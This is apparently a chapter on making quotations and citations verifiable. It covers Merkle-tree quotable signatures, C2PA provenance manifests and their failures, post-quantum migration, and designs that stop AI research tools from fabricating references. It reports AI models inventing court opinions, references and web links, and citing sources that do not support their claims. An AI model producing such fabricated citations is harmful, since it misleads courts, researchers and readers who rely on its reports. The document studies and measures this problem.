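Quotable signatures add a quoting operation to the key generation, signing and verifying of ordinary digital signatures. Quoting can be repeated, so someone who has only a signed paragraph can derive a signature for one sentence of it.

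The scheme depends on a Merkle tree, which is a way of combining many hashes into one. Boyar and colleagues use the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the dog", which has eight words:

```
                           ROOT
              /                           \
     The quick brown fox           jumps over the dog
       /           \                 /           \
  The quick     brown fox      jumps over      the dog
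   /    \        /    \         /     \        /    \
 The   quick  brown   fox    jumps   over    the    dog
```

Every entry in the diagram stands for a hash. The program makes the bottom row by hashing each word separately. To make each row above, it joins the hashes below in pairs and hashes each pair, until one hash is left. The publisher signs only this last hash, called the root.

To quote "jumps", the writer supplies that word and three hashes from the tree: those labelled "over", "the dog" and "The quick brown fox". The reader's software then works upward:

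1. Hash the word "jumps".
2. Join the result with the hash for "over" and hash them, which gives the hash for "jumps over".
3. Join that with the hash for "the dog" and hash them, which gives the right half of the tree.
4. Join the hash for "The quick brown fox" with that and hash them, which gives the root.

The software then checks the publisher's signature against this root. If someone had changed "jumps" to "leaps", the hash in step 1 and every later hash would be different, so the root would no longer match the signature. Quoting "The quick" takes only two extra hashes, one for "brown fox" and one for the right half of the sentence. For either quotation, the signature also includes the number of words in the full text and the positions of the quoted words, which the software needs to rebuild the tree.

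### The forgery and the proof

In this simple form, the scheme lets an attacker forge a text. The attacker takes the hashes of "the" and "dog", joins them into one string of bytes, and presents the string as a word. The forged text has seven words: "The quick brown fox jumps over", followed by the string. When the software hashes this last "word", it gets the hash labelled "the dog" in the original tree. The root is unchanged, so the publisher's signature is valid for a text that the publisher never signed.

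The forged word is gibberish, so the trick wouldn't produce a believable false quotation, but it breaks the guarantee that only the publisher's own words can pass. The fix is to put the value 00 in front of every word before hashing it, and 01 in front of every pair of joined hashes. The attacker's string then gets the prefix 00 and the genuine pair gets 01, so their hashes differ. Boyar and colleagues took this fix from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates.

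With the prefixes in place, they prove that an attacker has a negligible chance of forging a quotation within a realistic amount of computing time, provided the hash function and the ordinary signature scheme are both secure. The attacker may ask the publisher to sign any number of texts of the attacker's choosing, and succeeds by producing a valid signature on something that isn't a quotation from any of those texts.

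The proof has two cases, depending on whether the publisher signed the root of the forged text. If it did not, the attacker has forged an ordinary signature. If it did, two different texts lead to the same root. Their trees differ lower down but share that root, so at some point on the path up from a difference, different inputs must give the same hash. This is a collision, which nobody should be able to find in a secure hash function. The attacker's chance of success is therefore at most the chance of breaking the signature scheme plus the chance of finding a collision.

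### What it costs

A tree for a text of *n* words contains 2*n* − 1 hashes. For a 10,000-word article, the publisher therefore computes

2 × 10,000 − 1 = 19,999 hashes

and one ordinary signature. A modern laptop can compute hundreds of thousands of hashes a second or more, so this takes a fraction of a second. The person quoting has to build the same tree, which takes another 19,999 hashes.

The size of the signature on a quotation depends on how many hashes it has to include. A continuous quotation needs few, because the missing hashes on each level of the tree lie just beyond its left and right ends. A tree for 10,000 words has 14 levels below the root, since 2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. The worst case needs two hashes on every level except the one directly below the root:

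2 × 14 − 2 = 26 hashes

A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the 26 hashes take up 832 bytes. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the quotation, so the limit is the same for 30 words as for 300.

Scattered words are more expensive because each needs its own path up the tree until the paths meet. For *t* words, Boyar and colleagues prove an upper limit of

*t* × (⌈log₂ *n*⌉ − ⌈log₂ *t*⌉ − 1) + 2^⌈log₂ *t*⌉

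where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For 30 words out of 10,000, this gives 30 × (14 − 5 − 1) + 32 = 272 hashes.

| Quotation from a 10,000-word text | Hashes at most | Size without the publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 30 consecutive words | 26 | 832 bytes |
| 30 scattered words | 272 | 8,704 bytes |
| Every second word | 5,000 | 160,000 bytes |

Quoting every second word of an article would take more data than attaching the whole article, but nobody quotes that way. For ordinary quotations, the data would fit easily in the hidden part of a web page or PDF. A printed brief would need a link to it.

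### Why gaps stay visible

The scheme counts any selection of words in their original order as a quotation. The spliced sentence about nurses, "Nurses on rotating night shifts recalled fewer words … after two days of rest", would therefore get a valid signature if the journal had signed Okafor and Lind's article. But the signature has to include the positions of the quoted words, in this case words 1 to 8 and 18 to 22 of a 22-word sentence. The reader's software can then show that nine words are missing, even if the writer leaves out the ellipsis, but someone still has to open the article to read them and discover that the cut reverses the finding.

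When signing, publishers could prevent some misleading cuts by building the tree from whole sentences instead of words, so that nobody can get a signature for half a sentence. The spliced quotation then fails verification, but so does an honest quotation of a single phrase. Boyar and colleagues also suggest that a publisher could forbid quotations with gaps, or partial quotations from sentences containing "not", "neither" or "never". The rule about negative words would not have protected the nurses' sentence, whose meaning depends on the word "but".

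Redactable signatures are closely related but are designed to keep removed text secret. They let someone black out parts of a signed document, such as the patient's name in a medical record, without invalidating the signature. Under the usual strict definition, a reader must not learn anything about the blacked-out parts, including whether they exist, so the spliced sentence would look continuous. Some early versions hid the removed words but not their number or location, which would be enough to reveal a splice.

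Quotable signatures don't guarantee that the unquoted text stays secret. In the example with "jumps", the reader receives the hash of the word "over" and could discover the word by hashing dictionary entries until one matched. Giving up secrecy makes the scheme faster. A quotable signature needs one slow public-key calculation for the whole text and fast hashing for everything else, while some redactable schemes need a public-key calculation for each part of the document.

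A writer who makes an honest edit, such as changing "The" to "[t]he", can't get a signature for the altered word, so the software would have to store the original words alongside the printed version. The publisher, the writer and the reader also have to split the text into words the same way, or accurate quotations will fail verification.

Boyar and colleagues were building a prototype with two parts, a library for publishers and a browser extension for readers. Copying a passage from a signed article was meant to copy its signature automatically. They had news in mind but also mention regulations and scientific publications. After consulting an editor at a company whose publishing was already highly automated, they concluded that signing would be simple to add. They left testing whether readers benefit to later studies. No court or major journal seems to issue quotable signatures, so the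 design is proven but does not yet have signed texts to work with.

### Quoting a document that nobody may see

Some sources are confidential, such as a company's internal policies or a patient's records. A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For a citation, the statement would be that the writer has a document with a given hash and that the quoted words appear at a given position in it.

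Lemma's *Citation Proof* describes a product that binds a quotation to its source in two stages. It first shows that the source matches a declared hash, then that the quoted words appear, character for character, at the declared position, all without giving the reader the document. Lemma says its proofs also cover the time of the answer, the version of the search index and the identity of the language model. These are the company's claims about its own product, and its descriptions include no error rates, costs or independent tests. The basic claim is plausible because the mathematics of such proofs is well established.

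Keeping the document secret makes the origin of the hash even more important. If a company invents a guideline and hashes it, the proof will succeed, and the reader can't inspect the guideline for signs of fabrication. An independent timestamp, or the signature of an outside auditor who has read the document, would give some protection. It is also harder to check whether a quotation supports a claim, because the reader can't see the surrounding text. The proof would succeed for a sentence from the guideline even if the next sentence withdrew it.

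A hash can't prove that an answer "relied on" a certain version of a document, although Lemma also suggests that a firm could use the record this way. A model could write an answer from memory and then attach a genuine quotation. As *ProvenAI* (2026) points out, a list of citations doesn't show which documents the model used. The project tests influence more directly by removing one document at a time and checking how the answer changes.

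### Signatures that have to last for decades

Readers may want to check a citation in a court opinion thirty years later, but a signature scheme may not stay secure that long. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

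Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are affected from an advisory the US National Security Agency (NSA) published three days earlier. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Many signature systems use these curves, which include P-256 and Ed25519. The NSA tells operators to look for them but still allows the larger curve P-384 and the older RSA method in some places. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA tolerates 2,048-bit RSA for old systems, although standard estimates rate it as weaker than P-256.

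Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA. Google has since announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities with P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. But Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) cites no specific weakness, and Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, notes that the company may simply be following official advice. Martin (2026) also reports, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, that Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is real and concerns algorithms in current use. It is therefore reasonable to suspect P-256, but nobody outside a small group knows what resources an attack would require.

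Breaking a signature scheme undermines citations that rely on old signatures as well as new ones. Suppose a court signed its opinions with P-256 from 2020 onward, and forging such signatures becomes practical in 2030. A forger could then sign an invented opinion and date it 2021. Both the forgery and the court's genuine opinions would pass verification, so a valid signature would no longer prove that the court issued an opinion. A timestamp from before 2030 would distinguish a genuine opinion from the forgery, because the forger could not have obtained one for a signature made later.

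That works only while the timestamp itself is secure, because the timestamping authority also uses a signature. Archives therefore renew the timestamp before its algorithm fails, using a stronger algorithm and covering both the document and the old evidence. Starting after forgery has become practical is too late. The renewals have to continue for as long as the citation matters.

Hashes look safer than signatures. The advisory's list of suspect algorithms, as quoted by Valsorda, includes signature and key-exchange methods but no hash functions. Slides from the security conference TROOPERS class SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, as resistant to quantum computers, and RSA and elliptic-curve signatures as vulnerable. The December statement doesn't explicitly clear any hash function, so the conclusion that hashes are safer is an inference from public information. If that inference is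 right, readers could still check a hash-bound quotation as long as they had a trustworthy copy of the hash, for example in a journal's printed volumes.

A quotable signature would be fairly easy to repair, because only the signature on the root depends on the threatened mathematics. The tree itself consists of hashes. A publisher could sign the old root again with a post-quantum algorithm, and the new signature could replace the old one in every existing quotation, leaving its 26 hashes unchanged. In their original design, Boyar and colleagues suggested a post-quantum signature for long-term security.

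The new signatures are larger. A P-256 signature is 64 bytes, compared with at least 2,420 for ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature that the National Security Agency recommends, and at least 7,856 for SLH-DSA, another NIST standard. The complete signature on a continuous quotation from a 10,000-word article would grow from about 0.9 kilobytes to about 3.3 with ML-DSA or 8.7 with SLH-DSA. SLH-DSA may be worth the extra space for texts that have to last, because it relies only on hash functions, which the rest of a quotable signature already depends on.

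A newer algorithm is not necessarily safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model in July 2026 to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. *Cryptographic agility* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises organisations to make sure they can change algorithms. Publishers could go further and sign each text with two unrelated schemes, so that a forger would have to break both.

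Adding a new signature doesn't help readers whose software still accepts the old one. Hurst points out that if attackers can forge website certificates under an old authority, every program that still trusts that authority is exposed, even if it also trusts the replacement. A citation checker would therefore have to reject signatures from a court's old key unless a secure timestamp showed they were made before the break.

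## Provenance manifests and the C2PA standard for text

Many companies already sign whole files under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), though publishers don't yet issue quotable signatures. The coalition draws on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and markets its standard as Content Credentials. A signed file comes with a provenance manifest, a record of who made the file, with what tool and from what materials. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera that produces these manifests. C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications for photos, videos and other media. Version 2.3, dated January 2026, extended the standard to plain text.

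Manifests could help with citations in two ways. A publisher could sign an article so that readers can recognise an authentic copy, and an AI tool could sign its report together with a list of the files it used.

### The parts of a manifest

C2PA (2026) sets out the structure in its technical specification. If a journal signed the imaginary article by Okafor and Lind, the manifest would contain:

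- Assertions: statements about the article, such as which program produced the file and what edits it made.
- Hard binding: an assertion with a hash of the article. A manifest can have only one.
- Ingredients: assertions that record existing files from which the journal built the article, such as a chart.
- Claim: a list of all the assertions with the hash of each, plus the name of the software that compiled it.
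- Signature: a digital signature on the claim, stored with a certificate that identifies the signer.

If someone changes a word of the article, its hash no longer matches the one in the hard binding. If they replace the hash in the hard binding, that assertion no longer matches the claim. If they also update the claim, the signature fails, and only the holder of the private key can create a new one.

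The manifest usually sits inside the file, so adding it changes the file. The signing software therefore leaves a range of bytes out of the hash. In the specification's example, this range starts at byte 9,960 and is 4,213 bytes long. The signer can exclude other parts of the file too, and anyone can then alter those parts without breaking the signature. A validator, the program that checks manifests, reports these extra exclusions as information rather than as a failure.

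The claim also separates statements the signer makes from statements the signing software collected elsewhere. Anything a person typed in belongs to the second group, so a valid signature doesn't mean that the signer vouches for a reference an author entered by hand.

### What a validator checks

The specification lets validators run their checks in any order. A natural one is:

1. Find the manifest, either in the file or at a linked location. A file that has passed through several tools may contain several manifests, and the last one is the active one.
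2. Test the signature on the claim with the public key in the certificate.
3. Check that the certificate was in date at signing, that its issuer has not revoked it, and that it comes from an authority on a trust list.
4. Hash each assertion and compare the result with the claim.
5. Check the manifests of any ingredients.
6. Hash the content, leaving out the excluded range, and compare the result with the hard binding.

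The manifest can then reach one of three states. The table shows how a forger could get an invented court opinion into each.

| State | Requirements | How an invented opinion could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | The manifest follows the format | The forger uses ordinary signing software |
| Valid | It is also unaltered, with a matching signature, a certificate that was in date and no report of revocation | The forger signs with a home-made certificate |
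| Trusted | The certificate also comes from an authority on the validator's trust list | The forger gets a listed product to sign the opinion |

A "valid" manifest is one that has not changed since somebody signed it. Under C2PA's guiding principles, its specifications should not include judgments about whether provenance data is good or bad. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that validated provenance does not prove that content is true.

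C2PA's "trusted" label usually applies to a product rather than an institution. The default trust list, introduced with version 2.0 in January 2024, covers certificates issued to hardware and software. If a court signed its opinions with a certificate from outside that list, a validator with default settings could report the manifest as valid but not trusted. The specification recommends that validators let users add authorities, and it permits a private "address book" of trusted signers. A law firm that cites the same few courts every week could manage this, but it would be tedious for a researcher who cites forty publishers.

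### Three ways to attach a manifest to text

PDFs could hold manifests before 2026, and C2PA added support for EPUB books and common office formats in November 2023. These formats matter most for citation because courts and journals usually publish PDFs. A PDF can also hold appended updates, each with its own manifest, so a later addition need not erase the original record.

A plain text file has no separate place to store a manifest. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard put the manifest among the characters of the text, and version 2.4, from April 2026, offers three methods. The table is based on Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Encypher sells text-signing services and says it wrote C2PA's text specification.

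| Type of text | Where the manifest goes | Data added by a 5,000-byte manifest | What happens when a reader copies a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Invisible characters at the end | About 20 kilobytes | The manifest comes along only if the passage includes the end |
| Structured text, such as source code or Markdown | A marked comment block | About 7 kilobytes, or a short link | The manifest stays behind unless the reader copies the block |
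| HTML | The head of the web page | About 7 kilobytes, or a short link | The manifest stays behind |

The plain-text method uses Unicode variation selectors, invisible characters that normally follow a visible one and select a particular form of it, such as the colour version of a heart symbol. Unicode has 256 of them, one for each possible byte value, so software can turn each byte of the manifest into one selector without changing how the text looks.

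In UTF-8, the usual encoding, 16 of the selectors take three bytes each and the other 240 take four. If all byte values are equally common in the manifest, the average is

(16 × 3 + 240 × 4) ÷ 256 ≈ 3.94 bytes

and an illustrative manifest of 5,000 bytes adds

5,000 × 3.94 ≈ 19,700 bytes

plus a few dozen bytes for a header. For an article of 60,000 characters, that is about a third more data. A signed note of 200 characters would become about a hundred times as large. By comparison, a quotable signature on a continuous passage from a 10,000-word article takes about 0.9 kilobytes.

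C2PA version 2.3 allows only elliptic-curve and RSA signatures, including P-256 and Ed25519, the curves that came under suspicion in December 2026. Replacing a 64-byte P-256 signature with a stronger, 2,420-byte ML-DSA signature would add about 9.3 kilobytes to a plain text file, and the larger keys in the certificates would add more.

The comment block for structured text is visible but easy to ignore. In a Python program, *c2pa-structured-text*, a software library for this method, puts it on one line:

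`# -----BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST----- (link or encoded manifest) -----END C2PA MANIFEST-----`

An encoded manifest uses Base64, which turns every three bytes into four ordinary characters, so 5,000 bytes become 6,668 characters. A link is much shorter but works only while the linked file is online. C2PA also allows manifests to be stored in a separate repository for files that can't contain them.

The methods for plain and structured text also hash the text differently, according to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library. For plain text, the program first removes the manifest and normalises the rest to a standard Unicode form called NFC. For structured text, it hashes the bytes as they appear in the file, apart from the excluded block. Under either method, the hash no longer matches if a word processor turns straight quotation marks into curly ones, so a hard binding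 fails over changes that a quotation match can ignore.

### The objection from Unicode

In January 2026, Constable and Hadley told Unicode's technical committee in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that the plain-text method breaks the Unicode standard. The method encodes a signature as a long run of variation selectors. These characters are legitimate, but the standard has binding rules about which sequences may contain them, and such a run does not follow those rules.

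Unicode had recently considered a simpler proposal to add two invisible control characters to mark text as AI-generated. Its reviewers replied that such information belongs in a layer above the text and that invisible control characters can disrupt searching and display. Unicode had already deprecated or abandoned several similar schemes, including invisible tags for a text's language.

Constable and Hadley concede that this reply would probably not have been adequate for C2PA, because C2PA's design is unlikely to disrupt search or text display. Their objection therefore rests on Unicode's rules rather than on observed damage. It still matters in practice, because a program could delete improper variation sequences, and the manifest with them, while following those rules.

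Neither organisation seems to have published a decision on the dispute. Constable and Hadley asked whether Unicode should clarify its rules and set up a liaison with C2PA, but made no formal proposal. Version 2.4 kept the method. According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the specification limits it to cases where no other way of embedding a manifest is feasible. *Content Binding* (2026), a draft submitted in April to the IETF, the internet standards body, would instead place metadata between visible lines of ordinary characters. Like all Internet-Drafts, it has no official standing, and it was due to expire on 12 October 2026.

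### Copying one sentence from a signed article

Suppose the journal has signed Okafor and Lind's article as plain text, and a writer copies the sentence about nurses on night shifts from the middle. The invisible characters that encode the manifest are at the end of the article, so the writer doesn't copy them. A validator that examines the copied sentence finds no manifest to test.

If the same sentence were the last one in the article, the copy could include the manifest. The signature on the claim would still be valid, but the validator would report a mismatch because the hard binding contains the hash of the whole article and the validator would be hashing only one sentence. It would report the same mismatch if the writer had changed "recalled fewer words" to "recalled more words". According to the specification, a mismatch can mean either that someone altered the file or that the manifest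 belongs to a different file.

Copied manifests can also interfere with other checks. A text with more than one manifest of this kind fails validation, so an AI tool that pasted the endings of two signed articles into its report would have to remove their manifests before signing. Ordinary text search also compares invisible characters, so a quotation with 5,000 of them attached would not match a clean copy of the article. The normalising step in a quotation match should therefore delete any C2PA manifest, which begins with a recognisable marker, but keep other variation selectors, because emoji and some writing systems need them.

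For now, a reader has to get the complete signed article, validate it, and search it for the quotation. This works well if the article is free to read. The standard offers "soft bindings", which are watermarks or fingerprints that identify similar content, to find an article whose manifest has become detached. A fingerprint might lead from a long excerpt to the signed original, but it can't prove that the excerpt is accurate.

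C2PA can use Merkle trees for video, so software can check one segment of a film without having the rest, but it uses a single hash for a whole plain text document. The specification lets organisations define their own assertions, so a publisher could probably add the root of a Merkle tree built from an article's words. The manifest's signature would then cover the root, and a reader could verify one sentence with a few extra hashes. No publisher seems to have tried this.

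### Listing an AI report's sources as ingredients

An AI research tool could record each document it opened as an ingredient of its report. Here is a simplified sketch of such a manifest, in which the second source is the opinion that ChatGPT invented in *Mata v. Avianca*:

```
signer:        "Research Assistant", a software product
hard binding:  hash of the report without this manifest
ingredient 1:  Okafor and Lind, "Night Shifts and Recall"
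               manifest was valid when added
ingredient 2:  Varghese v. China Southern Airlines
               no manifest
```

The invented opinion would not make the report's manifest invalid. The specification has a code for an ingredient without a manifest, `ingredient.unknownProvenance`, but treats it as informational, not as a failure. Since few articles and court opinions have manifests, nearly every source in a real report would get this code, and readers would probably learn to ignore it.

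If the signature is valid and the signer is honest, the manifest shows which files the tool recorded. That would be useful once a dispute arises. In *Mata*, it could have shown whether the opinions came from a legal database or had no recorded source.

A report's manifest provides weaker evidence about its sources than about the report itself. When a tool adds a signed article as an ingredient, it must validate the article and store the result. A reader's validator can later recheck the article's manifest, but it can compare only the report with a hard binding because it doesn't have the article's text. The reader therefore relies on the tool's statement that the article's text matched. For a source with neither a manifest nor certain embedded metadata, the tool may use any identifier, even an arbitrary number. A tool designed for citations should therefore also store hash-bound quotations.

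A list of ingredients can also be incomplete. A validator can't detect a document the tool read but never recorded, or one it recorded but didn't use. Someone who later builds on the report can remove an ingredient from its manifest, a step C2PA calls redaction. The new manifest must record that an assertion is missing, so readers can tell that someone removed an ingredient, though perhaps not which one.

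The list also does not show which sentences cite which sources. The tool could record Okafor and Lind's article and then cite it for a link to dementia that appears nowhere in it, and the manifest would still be valid.

No AI research product seems to publish reports with their sources listed this way. The nearest common practice is to list the original of an edited file as an ingredient, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's signing program, c2patool, has done by default since May 2026. This preserves the history of an edited photo, but a cited article is not an earlier version of the report that cites it.

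Signed text is also rare. GPO's signatures on federal documents are ordinary PDF signatures, not C2PA manifests. No court or major journal seems to attach manifests to its text, so even a tool that recorded its sources carefully would find few signatures to check.

### Where trust in manifests has failed

On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released software that added a C2PA signing service to its Z6III camera. By 5 September, the company had suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). A photographer, Adam Horshack, had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine a signed photo with an unsigned one and sign the result. He later got the camera to put a mathematically valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

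Later that month, Nikon told users it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued for the service, but this didn't fully solve the problem. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available validators did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced the check, his images correctly failed validation. Existing users could also keep signing new images as long as they didn't connect their cameras to Nikon's online service.

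Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) date the revocation to November 2025 in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, as part of a wider security analysis. When they tested one of the forged images, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

The specification allows such results because it lets validators skip the online revocation check. C2PA did this to protect privacy, since a query to the certificate's issuer can reveal what a reader is looking at. C2PA also rules out downloadable lists of revoked certificates because they can be long. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the lists would protect privacy better than individual queries. Under the current rules, if someone stole a journal's key, forged articles could pass some validators long after the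 journal had revoked its certificate.

The same team found several other weaknesses in images, and most would also matter for signed text.

| What Golaszewski and colleagues found | What it could mean for a cited text |
|---|---|
| An image from an Arizona state pilot validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed | An old source may become impossible to verify |
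| They replaced the trusted timestamp on an image without detection | A reader can't be sure when the publisher signed |
| They changed the location recorded in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which leaves that field out of the hash | If a publisher excludes a byline or date from the hash, anyone can change it |
| Validators certified under C2PA's programme disagreed about the same file | Two readers may get opposite answers about one source |

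The first failure was partly due to an expired certificate. A manifest without a timestamp stops being valid when its certificate expires, so publishers who want lasting citations need to add a timestamp, which C2PA recommends but doesn't require. The specification's introduction describes an ordinary signed photograph and says that its manifest "would remain valid indefinitely".

Certification offers limited reassurance because C2PA relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't inspect their source code. Golaszewski and colleagues credit version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro with adopting some of their suggestions, but say version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns. They advise against using C2PA as legal evidence for now. They criticize how C2PA combines hashes, signatures and certificates, not the underlying cryptography. A validator that always checked revocation would have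 caught Horshack's images.

### Marking AI text under European law

Constable and Hadley suggest that the European Union's AI Act may explain the hurry to put manifests in plain text. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that use. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content*, that duty covers material that has had no human review or editorial control.

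These duties apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission announced the final code on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). The Commission has also planned guidelines on which systems the article covers and whether companies can show compliance by other means.

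Microsoft had intended to argue that plain text should be exempt, according to Constable and Hadley. The final code excludes several kinds of output from marking. Reed Smith lists translations, source code, short outputs, exchanges between machines and intermediate drafts in closed production systems, but not plain text as a category.

A C2PA manifest can mark text as AI-made, but it does not show whether the citations are accurate. A report with forty invented references would get the same mark as one with forty accurate ones, and a brief that a lawyer wrote without AI would get no mark even if it misquoted every case. At most, the mark could help a court or journal decide which documents to check first. Its absence would prove little, because retyping a text or printing and scanning it removes an invisible manifest.

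In *Noland*, a surviving mark might have alerted the court that AI had contributed to the brief, but the judges would still have had to open the cited opinions to find the false quotations.

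## Producing AI text whose citations can be checked

Besides checking finished text for invented sources, developers can design an AI tool so that it can't produce them. Tools for grounded generation, which answer from documents they can search, differ in how much of each citation the model generates and how much ordinary software fills in. The model can make fewer citation errors when software fills in more of the citation.

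### Four ways to write a citation

Suppose an AI tool has retrieved Okafor and Lind's imaginary article about nurses on night shifts and is about to cite it. In the loosest design, the model writes the whole reference, including the authors, title and web address. Retrieving the article makes a correct reference more likely, but nothing in this design ensures that the reference matches the article. The model can still get the year wrong, give a web address that doesn't work or add another reference from memory.

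Citation by passage number is stricter. Software cuts the retrieved documents into numbered passages, the model ends each sentence with a passage number, and the software turns that number into a link. If the software rejects numbers that aren't on the list, the model can't cite a document that wasn't retrieved. It can still pick the wrong passage, and because it writes the sentence itself, it can still put invented words in quotation marks. The numbering can also fail. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, found that reports by the open-source research system MS-Agent sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the sources.

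Software can rule out false quotations only by copying the quoted words from the stored document. Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* describes such a design for healthcare, where a changed word could alter a dose. The model chooses which section to quote, and a database lookup fetches the text. Readers see the copied text on a blue background, so they can tell it from the model's own words. Willison (2024) explains that the only way to guarantee unaltered text is to keep it out of the model: "don't send it through the LLM in the first place".

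Anthropic's *Citations* documents a similar feature for developers. The software splits each source into sentences, unless the developer supplies other units. The model marks its citations in a fixed format, and the software converts each one into a position in the document and the text at that position. Characters are counted from zero, and the end position is the one just after the last cited character, so a citation of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" at the start of a plain text document would run from 0 to 43. A developer could turn this record into a hash-bound quotation by adding the document's hash.

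Anthropic guarantees that every citation points to a real place in the supplied documents. When the cited units are whole sentences, this should also prevent splices like the one that reversed the finding about the nurses. The model could still leave out a qualification in the next sentence or misstate the finding in its own words beside the quotation. The guarantee also doesn't cover text that the model puts in quotation marks in its own prose.

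A reference list built by code applies the same idea to bibliographies. The program keeps a registry of the documents it has retrieved, with details from a catalogue or the document itself. The model cites an entry, and the program prints the reference. This doesn't protect quotations, so a careful tool would use software to copy those too.

| Design | What the model types | Errors ruled out | Errors that remain |
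|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form citation | The sentence and the whole reference | None | All five kinds |
| Passage number | The sentence and a number | Fabricated source | False or altered quotation, unsupported citation |
| Quotation copied by software | Its own sentence and a pointer | Fabricated source, false quotation in the copied text | Misleading choice of passage, unsupported citation |
| Code-built reference list | The sentence and a registry entry | Fabricated source, most wrong details | False or altered quotation, unsupported citation |

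These designs all depend on the stored documents being genuine. None of them prevents a citation that fails to support its claim, because the model still selects the passage cited for each claim.

### What a code-built reference list changed

FirstPrinciples, a company that builds AI tools for research, compared two versions of its literature search system, one in which the model wrote the reference list and one in which code built it from a registry. Sadeghi and Khajavi, in *Lab Notes*, describe how the company's checker, CiteVerify, examined 46 physics reports under each version. It looked up every reference in scholarly catalogues, then compared each claim with the cited paper's abstract and, if the abstract was inconclusive, with the full text. Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) explain this method in detail in *DEEPSCIVERIFY*.

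| | List written by the model | List built by code |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | 725 | 907 |
| Fabricated | 2 | 0 |
| Real source with wrong details | 10 | 2 |
| Exactly right | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| Claim-citation pairs checked | 3,293 | 4,611 |
| Pairs in which the source contradicts the claim | 65 (2.0%) | 86 (1.9%) |

Fabricated references were already rare in the older version, at 2 in 725. If that rate had not changed, there would have been about an 8 percent chance of finding none among 907. The better reason to credit the registry is that a program that prints only stored entries can't fabricate one. The fall in faulty references of both kinds, from 12 to 2, is also hard to attribute to chance.

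The two remaining faults may have come from an incorrect catalogue record or from the checker. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report in *CITECHECK* that their detector put 88.9 percent of test references in the right category (exact, minor error or fabricated). About two-thirds of the references in that benchmark contained deliberate errors.

The registry had no clear effect on whether sources supported the claims. Contradictions rose from 65 to 86, which Sadeghi and Khajavi attribute to stricter evaluation of a larger set, but their share of all pairs hardly changed. Average support rates for the ten physics subtopics ranged from 58.7 to 91.9 percent across the two versions. Support rose from 49.5 to 81.6 percent in one nuclear physics report and from 50.0 to 88.9 percent in one particle physics report.

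Most reports improved, but some on soft matter, plasma and condensed matter got worse. Reports that started with low support improved the most. Some of that improvement would happen even without a better design, because each version ran only once and an unusually bad run tends to be followed by a more typical one.

The unsupported citations that remained were mostly subtle. In some, a report said a numerical limit was missing when the cited paper contained it. In others, a report cited a background paper as evidence for a forecast. The references were real, so no registry could have prevented these errors.

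*BizSage* (2026) presents a system for business research and reports its developers' own check of the citations in 20 literature surveys from each of several systems. BizSage had no invented references among 894, while InternAgent-1.5 had five and EvoScientist had two. But about 40 percent of InternAgent-1.5's real references came from unrelated fields, which a check that references exist would not have detected.

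### Invented links and dead links

Many AI tools cite web addresses instead of formal references. If a link doesn't open, the tool may have invented it, or the page may have since disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to distinguish these cases by requesting each address and searching the Wayback Machine for saved copies of any that failed. They classed failed links with a saved copy as stale and the rest as hallucinated.

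They applied this test to ten systems from 2024 and 2025. Some were models that could search the web before answering, and two were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports.

| System | Probably invented | Real page, now offline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.8% | 1.1% |
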